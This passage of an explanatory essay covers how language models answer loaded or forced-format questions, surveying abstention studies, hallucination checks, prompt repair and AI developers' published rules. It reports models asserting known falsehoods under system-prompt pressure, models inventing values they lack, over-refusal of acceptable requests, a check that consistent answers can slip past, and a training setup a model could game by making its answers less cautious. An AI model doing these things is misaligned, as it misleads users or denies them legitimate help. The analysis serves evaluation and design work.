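| GPT-4.1-nano | 79.6% | 70.5% | 52.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 32.1% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 14.5% |
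| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 25.4% | 16.2% | 81.6% |

Naming the possible fault helped all six models, but the instruction about being unsure made three of them slightly or clearly worse. Kim and Jung tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-8B only with the most specific instruction and with reasoning. Under those conditions, Qwen3-8B chose a wrong option 11.0% of the time.

Two of GPT-5-mini's replies show why "if you are unsure" may be the wrong condition. In one, the model calculated that a sum was about 1.58198, found no such option and picked 1.618 as the closest. In the other, it calculated that the answer was 3, found no such option and concluded that the question must have meant a related problem whose answer is 6. The model was not unsure of the mathematics in either case. Like the children who assumed that an adult would not ask an unanswerable question, it treated the list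 as evidence that one of the options had to be right.

Changing the loss for a wrong answer from 0.5 to 2 points altered these rates by no more than 1.5 percentage points. This is a fairly weak test of penalties, because a right answer scored 4 points. At the three losses Kim and Jung used, a model should answer whenever its confidence is above 11%, 20% and 33% respectively, so a model with 50% confidence in its choice should have answered every time.

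Without written reasoning, the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3.0 Flash did only slightly worse, probably because they could still produce hidden reasoning. Flash-Lite was also on a low thinking setting, but its failure rate rose from 16.2% to 81.6%. Its accuracy on the original questions fell too, from 96.5% to 55.4%, so it often could no longer work out the missing answer.

### Room for reasons and doubts

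A free-text field beside a closed one lets the model add a qualification, but it doesn't correct the closed value. On Usman's support tickets, GPT-5.5 wrote "no quote available" in a text field and still invented the customer's mood in the closed field. A program that reads only the mood field misses that note. Unless the software shows the value and the note together, the note has the same weakness as an explanation given on redirect examination.

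The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) uses extra fields to separate a guess from an answer. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and "I don't know" scores 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above 70%. A model that responds "I don't know" must then add its best guess and its confidence in that guess. The reader still gets information that "I don't know" alone would leave out, and can see that the model did not give the guess as its answer.

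Putting a text field before the closed answer field can also improve the answer, since a model that answers first tends to justify the answer it has already given. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of hard mathematics problems when it could reason freely, 51% in a light JSON format, and only 10% when it had to submit its answer through a function call, where in practice it wrote no reasoning. Adding fields doesn't help if most of them are redundant, as the model solved 34% when the prompt required a long, repetitive form.

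Models can even do better with a reasoning field than in free text. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did 4% to 13% better on logic puzzles in structured formats. In free text, the models often started by filling in a table before they had worked through the clues, whereas the JSON format made them reason in order.

Reasoning may also help models abstain. *CLEAR* (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that reasoning made most of them better at choosing "None of the above" when the right answer was missing. This gain was larger than the gain in accuracy.

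Answer formats that leave room for a qualification make replies longer and messier. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) reports that software had more trouble extracting answers from models that gave their reasons first, though further training largely removed the problem. Separate fields for the reasons and the answer should also help.

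### Checking the question before answering

Like an objection, a separate first step can stop a question before the model commits to an answer. The software might have a model list the question's assumptions and check each one before the question is passed on. In their study of false presuppositions, Wang and colleagues traced the false alarms from this process to the fact-checking step, because the models tended to reject whatever they could not confirm.

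Without documents to consult, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 32.8% of the true assumptions in questions about cancer, but only 21.6% when it reasoned first. On a synthetic set, a few relevant passages raised Llama-3-8B's acceptance of true assumptions from 22.7% to 44.3%, but giving it every available passage lowered the figure to 12.7%. A developer could let the check on a question's assumptions return "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown", stop the question only when the evidence contradicts an assumption, and put unknown assumptions in a note.

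In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (September 2026), Şenol tested a method that checks the model's knowledge instead of the question's assumptions. The model lists the facts it needs, gives each a confidence score from 0 to 1, and answers only if the average reaches a threshold. Şenol gave eleven models 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. Every model improved with a threshold of 0.9. The models answered 87.6% of the questions, and wrong answers fell from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%.

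Each model abstained about 100 times on average. When forced to answer those same questions, it had got about 69 right and 31 wrong. The check was better than abstaining at random, which would have caught about 13 errors per hundred abstentions. But under the scoring rule, giving up 69 right answers to avoid 31 wrong ones improves the score only if a wrong answer loses more than about 2.2 times as many points as a right one gains. A penalty that large may be appropriate for medical advice but not for a pub quiz.

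On 300 questions requiring short written answers, five models cut their wrong answers from 41.2% to 27.4% while answering 83.0% of the questions. Şenol compared the method only with prompts that did not let the model abstain. A simple "I don't know" option might have produced part of the same gain with one call to the model instead of three.

### Outside checks

An outside check uses software to examine the model's answer and decide whether to withhold it. *Second Guess* (2026) describes a simple version for multiple-choice questions. The software gives the model each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added to the options, and treats any change of answer as an abstention. This can catch unstable answers even if the model never picks "I don't know", but it misses a wrong answer that the model gives both times.

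Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a more elaborate outside check in a study published in April 2026. The software asks the same question three times and measures how well the answers agree ($A$). It also rewords the question and compares the answers ($P$), and measures how much of the answer's vocabulary appears in the supplied documents ($C$). Each measure runs from 0 to 1, and the software blocks the answer if

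$$1 - \frac{A + P + C}{3} > 0.55$$

Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. The documents contained the answers to ten of them. The other forty had missing, contradictory or irrelevant evidence, or came with pressure to answer confidently.

| Share of questions with an unsupported answer | No defence | Instruction only | Outside check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |
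| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

On these questions, the outside check added almost nothing to the instruction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the difference was one question out of 50. The check did more when Hintsanen asked 100 other questions without providing any documents. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained as instructed only 62 times, while the check blocked all 100 answers.

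The check's main weakness was contradictory evidence. When two documents disagreed, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini usually picked one and stuck to it, so the answers agreed with each other and used words from a document. Scores as low as 0.67, 0.46 and 0.26 were enough to pass, because they gave a combined score of 0.54. The check let through unsupported answers to 70% of these questions.

One-word answers would probably defeat the software more easily, because consistency is a poor sign of truth when the format allows only two answers. Suppose a model has no documents and says "yes" every time to a loaded question. Then $A$ and $P$ are both 1 and $C$ is 0, which gives 0.33, so the software passes the answer.

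With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions, as did the combined system. Hintsanen reports this as 10%, but with only ten questions the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question.

Moon tested a threshold applied outside the model, which needs only one extra call. The software asks the model in a new conversation whether its answer is correct, then adjusts the probability of "True" using questions with known answers. With a 50% threshold, the small models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line and no outside threshold, they answered only 7%. But the adjustment did not always work on other questions. When Moon tuned it on one quiz collection and applied it to another with a 75% threshold, the system scored worse than one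 that always abstained.

### Repairing a prompt and a form

Suppose someone has a folder of news articles and writes this prompt:

> Has the mayor stopped taking bribes? Answer yes or no only.

A repaired version keeps the question but lets the model object to it:

> Has the mayor stopped taking bribes? Use only the attached articles. Write one or two sentences about what they report, then finish with one label. Write FALSE PREMISE if the question assumes something the articles do not support. Otherwise write YES, NO or CANNOT TELL.

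If the articles never mention bribes, the model can now say so and finish with "FALSE PREMISE", a fixed label that a program can still read. The added sentences don't mention the mayor, so people can attach them to any question about a set of documents, including one that rests on an assumption they haven't noticed.

For a form, the developer can go further and remove the loaded word, "stopped". The original form has one required field, "mayor_has_stopped_taking_bribes", which accepts only "true" or "false". The repaired form has separate fields for whether the mayor took bribes in the past and whether the mayor takes them now.

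| Field, in this order | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| evidence | Text describing what the articles report about bribes, or "nothing" |
| bribes_in_the_past | "reported", "ruled out" or "not mentioned" |
| bribes_now | "reported", "ruled out" or "not mentioned" |
| note | Text, or empty |

The software can derive the answer to the original question from the two closed fields. It outputs that the mayor has stopped taking bribes only if the articles report past bribes and rule out present ones. If either field contains "not mentioned", it draws no conclusion. The form can also record that a mayor has only just started taking bribes, which neither "true" nor "false" would have described accurately.

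The note covers what the closed values leave out. For example, an article might repeat an anonymous accusation, which counts as "reported" but is far from proof. The software should display the note beside the result. The prompt should explain what each value means, because restricting a model to these values doesn't by itself make it choose the one that matches what it would otherwise have written.

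### Testing with answerable questions

A model that always writes "FALSE PREMISE" would pass any test made up only of loaded questions, so the repaired prompt also needs testing on articles about mayors who did take bribes. Kim and Jung's abstention test had no such control, because every question in it lacked a correct option and their original questions did not allow "ABSTAIN". The 100 questions that Hintsanen asked without documents also lacked this control.

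*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions written from research papers about the Arctic. As a control, each model got every question in two versions, one that included the right answer and one that replaced it with a wrong answer. Both versions included the option "I abstain from answering".

When the right answer was among the options, abstention rates ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra, with the three Claude models between 36.1% and 48.5%. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

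Wilcox and colleagues also measured what share of a model's abstentions were appropriate. If $N_3$ is the number of abstentions with the right answer present and $N_5$ the number with it absent, then

$$\text{abstention precision} = \frac{N_5}{N_3 + N_5}$$

Astra abstained 63.0% of the time in one version and about 74.1% in the other, so its precision was about 54%, compared with 50% for a model that always abstained. Astra also had the best overall score, which counts both right answers and appropriate abstentions, but at 54.1% this was again only slightly better than always abstaining.

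Some of those abstentions may have been honest, since the models did not have the papers. A model that can't answer a question has good reason to abstain whether or not the right option is listed, and it can't detect when that option has been removed. Limiting both versions to questions that a model reliably gets right, as Kim and Jung did in part of their analysis, would show more clearly whether it abstains because the right option is missing.

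The share of objections that are wrong also depends on how common loaded questions are. Suppose a repaired form catches 90% of loaded questions and wrongly objects to 10% of ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 10% of its objections are wrong. If 13% of the questions have false premises, the rate Wang and colleagues found in chatbot conversations, 43% of its objections are wrong.

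## Instructing and training models to decline a format

Most chat users don't add an escape option or a field for notes to their questions. If a user asks "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes? Yes or no only", the model can obey and imply that the mayor took bribes, or it can break the format to avoid misleading the user. Developers influence that choice through written rules and training.

A model can usually follow the format and be honest. The two aims conflict when both permitted words would mislead, or when one is right only under a condition that the format leaves no room to state. Even then, the user probably wanted to save time without giving up accuracy. But some users need a single word, perhaps because they are counting answers, and the model often can't tell which kind of user it has.

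### Anthropic's permission to decline

A system prompt is text a company places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. In April 2026 Anthropic added a rule about short answers to the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. Willison (2026) quotes the rule in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. If people ask for a yes, a no or another very short response on a complex or contested issue, or about a contested figure, Claude can decline, give a nuanced answer and explain why a short one wouldn't be appropriate. Willison sees the rule as a guard against a "screenshot attack", in which someone forces a model to answer a controversial question with yes or no.

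Opus 4.6 launched in February without the rule, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) includes it in the version dated 9 November. Almost the same wording appears in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from September, and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), also dated 9 November. These two prompts tell Claude to treat moral and political questions as sincere, but say it need not accept every format a user requests. For questions about politicians and parties, the Opus 5 prompt tells Claude to state settled facts plainly but lets it decline to answer a contested question with yes or no.

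The rule permits Claude to decline the format but doesn't require it to, so a model that answers "yes" to a contested question has not broken it. The Opus 4.6 prompt is stricter about layout, requiring Claude to always comply when a user asks for no bullet points or bold text. The difference is reasonable, because removing bullet points doesn't change which claims Claude affirms. Making refusal optional also lets Claude give one-word answers to users with a good reason to want them, such as someone sorting a thousand opinion pieces into those for and against a tax.

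The rule doesn't mention false assumptions. "Complex" is broad enough to cover a loaded question, but the rule is in a part of the prompt about even-handedness, so a model could apply it only to controversies. Other parts of the Opus 5 prompt call for abstaining or checking on matters of fact, but none covers what to do when the user has also demanded a one-word answer.

| Question, followed by "yes or no only" | Relevant instruction in the Opus 5 prompt | Does it cover short formats? |
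|---|---|---|
| "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | Claude can decline the short form on a contested issue | Yes |
| "Did the minister resign last week?" | Without a search, Claude neither confirms nor denies claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify | No |
| "Does the attached report support this?", with nothing attached | Claude checks for itself whether there is a file | No |
| "Is 5 ml of this syrup right for my child?" | Claude asks for the child's age and weight if it has neither, and relies on the product's label | No |
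| "Has the mayor stopped taking bribes?" | Claude states settled facts about politicians plainly | No |

Claude can't follow the instruction about the minister if it answers only "yes" or "no", since one confirms the claim and the other denies it. It has to break either Anthropic's instruction or the user's format. The Fable 5.1 prompt creates the same conflict for a wider range of facts, because it tells Claude to admit that it doesn't know a fact when it has no real basis for an answer. A sentence extending the permission to questions Claude can't answer accurately in one word would resolve all these cases.

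These prompts apply to Anthropic's website and mobile apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for its coding tool, Claude Code, or its office tool, Claude Cowork, and that the published prompts leave out some instructions about tools and features. Developers who call the model from their own software have to write any such rule themselves, and the rule can't help if their software enforces the format. Anthropic's rule therefore applies where it is most likely to work, in chats where the format is only a request.

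Neither Anthropic's prompts nor Willison's articles give figures for how often Claude uses the permission. A tester could measure this by running the paired test on contested questions with and without the rule in the system prompt. This is worth checking because Usman found that a warning that worked well in prose often failed in forms.

### OpenAI's ranking of instructions

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave, and trains them to follow it. The October 2025 edition ranks instructions at five levels, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline (OpenAI, 2025). A developer's demand for a fixed format therefore outranks a user's request for an explanation, but neither can override root or system rules. Users and developers can explicitly override a user-level default, and even an implied wish can override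 a guideline, as when a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing.

It is hard to decide whether "yes or no only" overrides a default of honesty. A user who writes "Pretend that the mayor took bribes" has explicitly asked for a false assumption, while one who demands a one-word answer has asked for brevity without mentioning accuracy. Under the 2025 edition, a model should set aside an instruction that conflicts with the implied intent of a higher-ranked one, or that it suspects is mistaken. If it can't fulfil an instruction, it should say so and follow the rest, or refuse if it can't proceed.

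These passages support a reply such as "Neither, because nobody has accused the mayor". A user who didn't know this may well have wrongly assumed that one word would be enough. But a model could also treat the one-word limit as a style choice the user is entitled to make, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how the model should reply.

The choice is harder because the model doesn't know its audience. OpenAI notes that developers' programs typically need output in a precise format, and that a model called by such a program can't know whether a separate person will read the reply. The reply "Neither, because nobody has accused the mayor" helps a person but may cause an error in a program that accepts only one of two words.

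OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the 18 August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The update addresses a problem that Anthropic's rule on short answers does not cover. However, a rule about false premises can still fail under a format limit if a model applies it only when it has room to explain.

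A larger revision on 29 October organised the Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of them, honesty and transparency, means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, faithfulness to human intent, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. Both are reasons to include a qualification that the user would want to hear. They can conflict if the user reads the model's explanation and still insists on one word. The user's intent is then much clearer, so the model needs a reason based on honesty to refuse again.

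The October revision also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't explicitly address. A year earlier, OpenAI had defended detailed defaults, arguing that working everything out from general principles was impractical for a model and made its behaviour less predictable. Models have improved since then, but a developer whose program expects "yes" or "no" still needs predictable replies.

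Examples can make general values more predictable if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations lead to the same reply. A better example would be a loaded question for which the developer requires a yes-or-no answer, because the honest reply would break the format.

### When models don't follow the rules

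Writing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it, and OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec that its models did not yet fully reflect the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how well models follow it. Such tests can detect false assent only if they include the paired test, since a model may follow the honesty rules in prose but break them in a one-word answer.

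Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models when it evaluated the model. Mythos 5.1 more often complied with some system prompts that told it to assert claims it knew to be false. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, so the instruction not to guess applies to a model with a known weakness in a related area. However, an order to assert something false is stronger pressure than a one-word limit, and a model might comply with one but not the other.

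### Training a model to break a format

In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a scoring rule rewards or penalises each one, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Whether the model learns to decline a format depends on how the penalty for breaking the format compares with the penalty for a wrong answer.

Suppose a right one-word answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $L$ points, and an explanation that breaks the format loses $b$ points. If the model's best one-word answer has a probability $p$ of being right, that answer is worth $p - L(1-p)$ on average. Breaking the format scores better when

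$$p < \frac{L-b}{1+L}$$

With $L = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the model should explain itself whenever its chance of being right is below 40%. Raising $b$ to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 25%. If $b$ is 1 or more, the model never gains by breaking the format, even when both words are certain to be wrong. This makes precise Usman's suggestion that training puts format compliance ahead of admitting ignorance. An escape option is easier to train than a refusal because choosing "cannot tell" doesn't break the format, so $b$ is zero and the threshold rises to 50%.

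A developer may want a model to abstain readily on medical questions but rarely in a quiz. One way to train this is to vary the penalty for a wrong answer and state it in the prompt. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of being right on each question and earn 1 point for a right answer, with a wrong answer losing 0.5 points on half the questions and 3 points on the other half. Always answering would then average −0.375 points per question, always abstaining would average zero, and answering only when the penalty is low would average 0.125. Training should therefore favour a model that takes the stated penalty into account. The models that Moon and Wang's team tested largely failed to do this when they were prompted with such penalties but not trained on them.

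The experiments by Hu's and Góral's teams show that training can make models object more or less often. Neither team limited answers to yes or no. Góral's team came closer by requiring "A" or "B", but it did not test models trained specifically to decline a format.

Training directly against false assent would require both the restricted and the free-form answers from the paired test. A developer could penalise a model for answering "yes" in the restricted format to a claim that it doesn't affirm in its free-form answer. But if the developer keeps collecting new free-form answers during training, the model can avoid the penalty by making those answers less cautious. Writing "yes" instead of "probably, though the records are poor" would make its answers consistent but no more honest. Using free-form answers collected before training would remove that incentive, and the developer could test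 separately whether the model's ordinary prose had changed.

The training set would also need plain questions under the same limit, with a reward for answering them in one word. Otherwise the model could learn to object whenever a prompt includes "yes or no only". Anthropic found a similar problem when it evaluated Claude Sonnet 5 on cybersecurity-related coding tasks. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more requests it should have accepted.

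### The costs of declining

When a program receives an explanation instead of "yes" or "no", it often resends the question, which can undo the refusal. If a model declines 80% of the time and the software makes up to three independent attempts, there is a 49% chance that one of them will produce a one-word answer. The program then records that answer and may discard the refusals. A developer can avoid this by treating a second refusal as a result for a person to review.

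Permission to decline can also turn into evasion. Whether carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change is politically contested in some countries, but the scientific answer is "yes". A model that declines the short form because the subject is controversial would wrongly suggest that the science is in doubt. The Opus 5 prompt guards against this by telling Claude to state settled facts and broad consensus plainly, although that sentence is part of its guidance on politicians and parties. A rule about contested issues should depend on whether the evidence has settled the question, not on how controversial the subject is.

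A user who wanted one word may read only the first line of a long explanation. If the correction comes in the fourth paragraph, the reply is honest but the user may still keep the false belief. When a user asks for persuasive writing, some of Anthropic's prompts instruct Claude to end with opposing views or disputes about the facts, which a reader who stops early will miss.

Both companies have tried to make replies shorter. The Opus 4.7 prompt told Claude to disclose caveats briefly and spend most of a response on the main answer. OpenAI's February 2026 update to GPT-5.2 Instant was meant to put the most important information first more reliably. Its notes on a March update to GPT-5.3 Instant list fewer unnecessary caveats among the improvements. A correction is easier to notice in a shorter reply, but a general instruction to be concise could also lead the model to leave the correction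 out, as the results of Le Jeune and colleagues suggest.

### A short answer with one qualification

A model can often avoid both problems by adding a brief qualification to a short answer. If asked whether Obama was still president in December, it could write "No, if you mean last December," and if asked whether a mushroom is edible, "Yes, but only when cooked." Each reply is quick to read and includes the condition the reader needs. Costa, the federal appeals judge, wanted something similar from witnesses.

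Loaded questions need the opposite order, with the correction first. If a model is asked whether the mayor has stopped taking bribes and replies "No, the mayor never took any bribes", the "No" seems to mean that the bribes continue. A hurried reader, or a program that keeps only the first word, will miss the correction. A better reply is "The mayor never took bribes, so neither answer fits". The correction is also the main answer to the question, so a model told to keep caveats brief shouldn't shorten or omit it.

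The model should add a qualification only when it could change what the reader believes or does. If a model hedged as often as Vetticaden and colleagues' simulated witnesses, readers would learn to skip its qualifications, including the ones that matter. "Did Napoleon win the battle of Waterloo?" needs only "No". On a contested question, it may be useful to explain why people disagree, as in "People disagree, mainly about how much animal suffering matters."

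This kind of reply still breaks a strict yes-or-no rule, so it suits chats better than programs that accept only two values. The user also has to read a few extra words, a minor inconvenience compared with acting on a misleading "yes". The extra words matter more to somebody with a thousand answers to count, who would do better to add a third label to the prompt.
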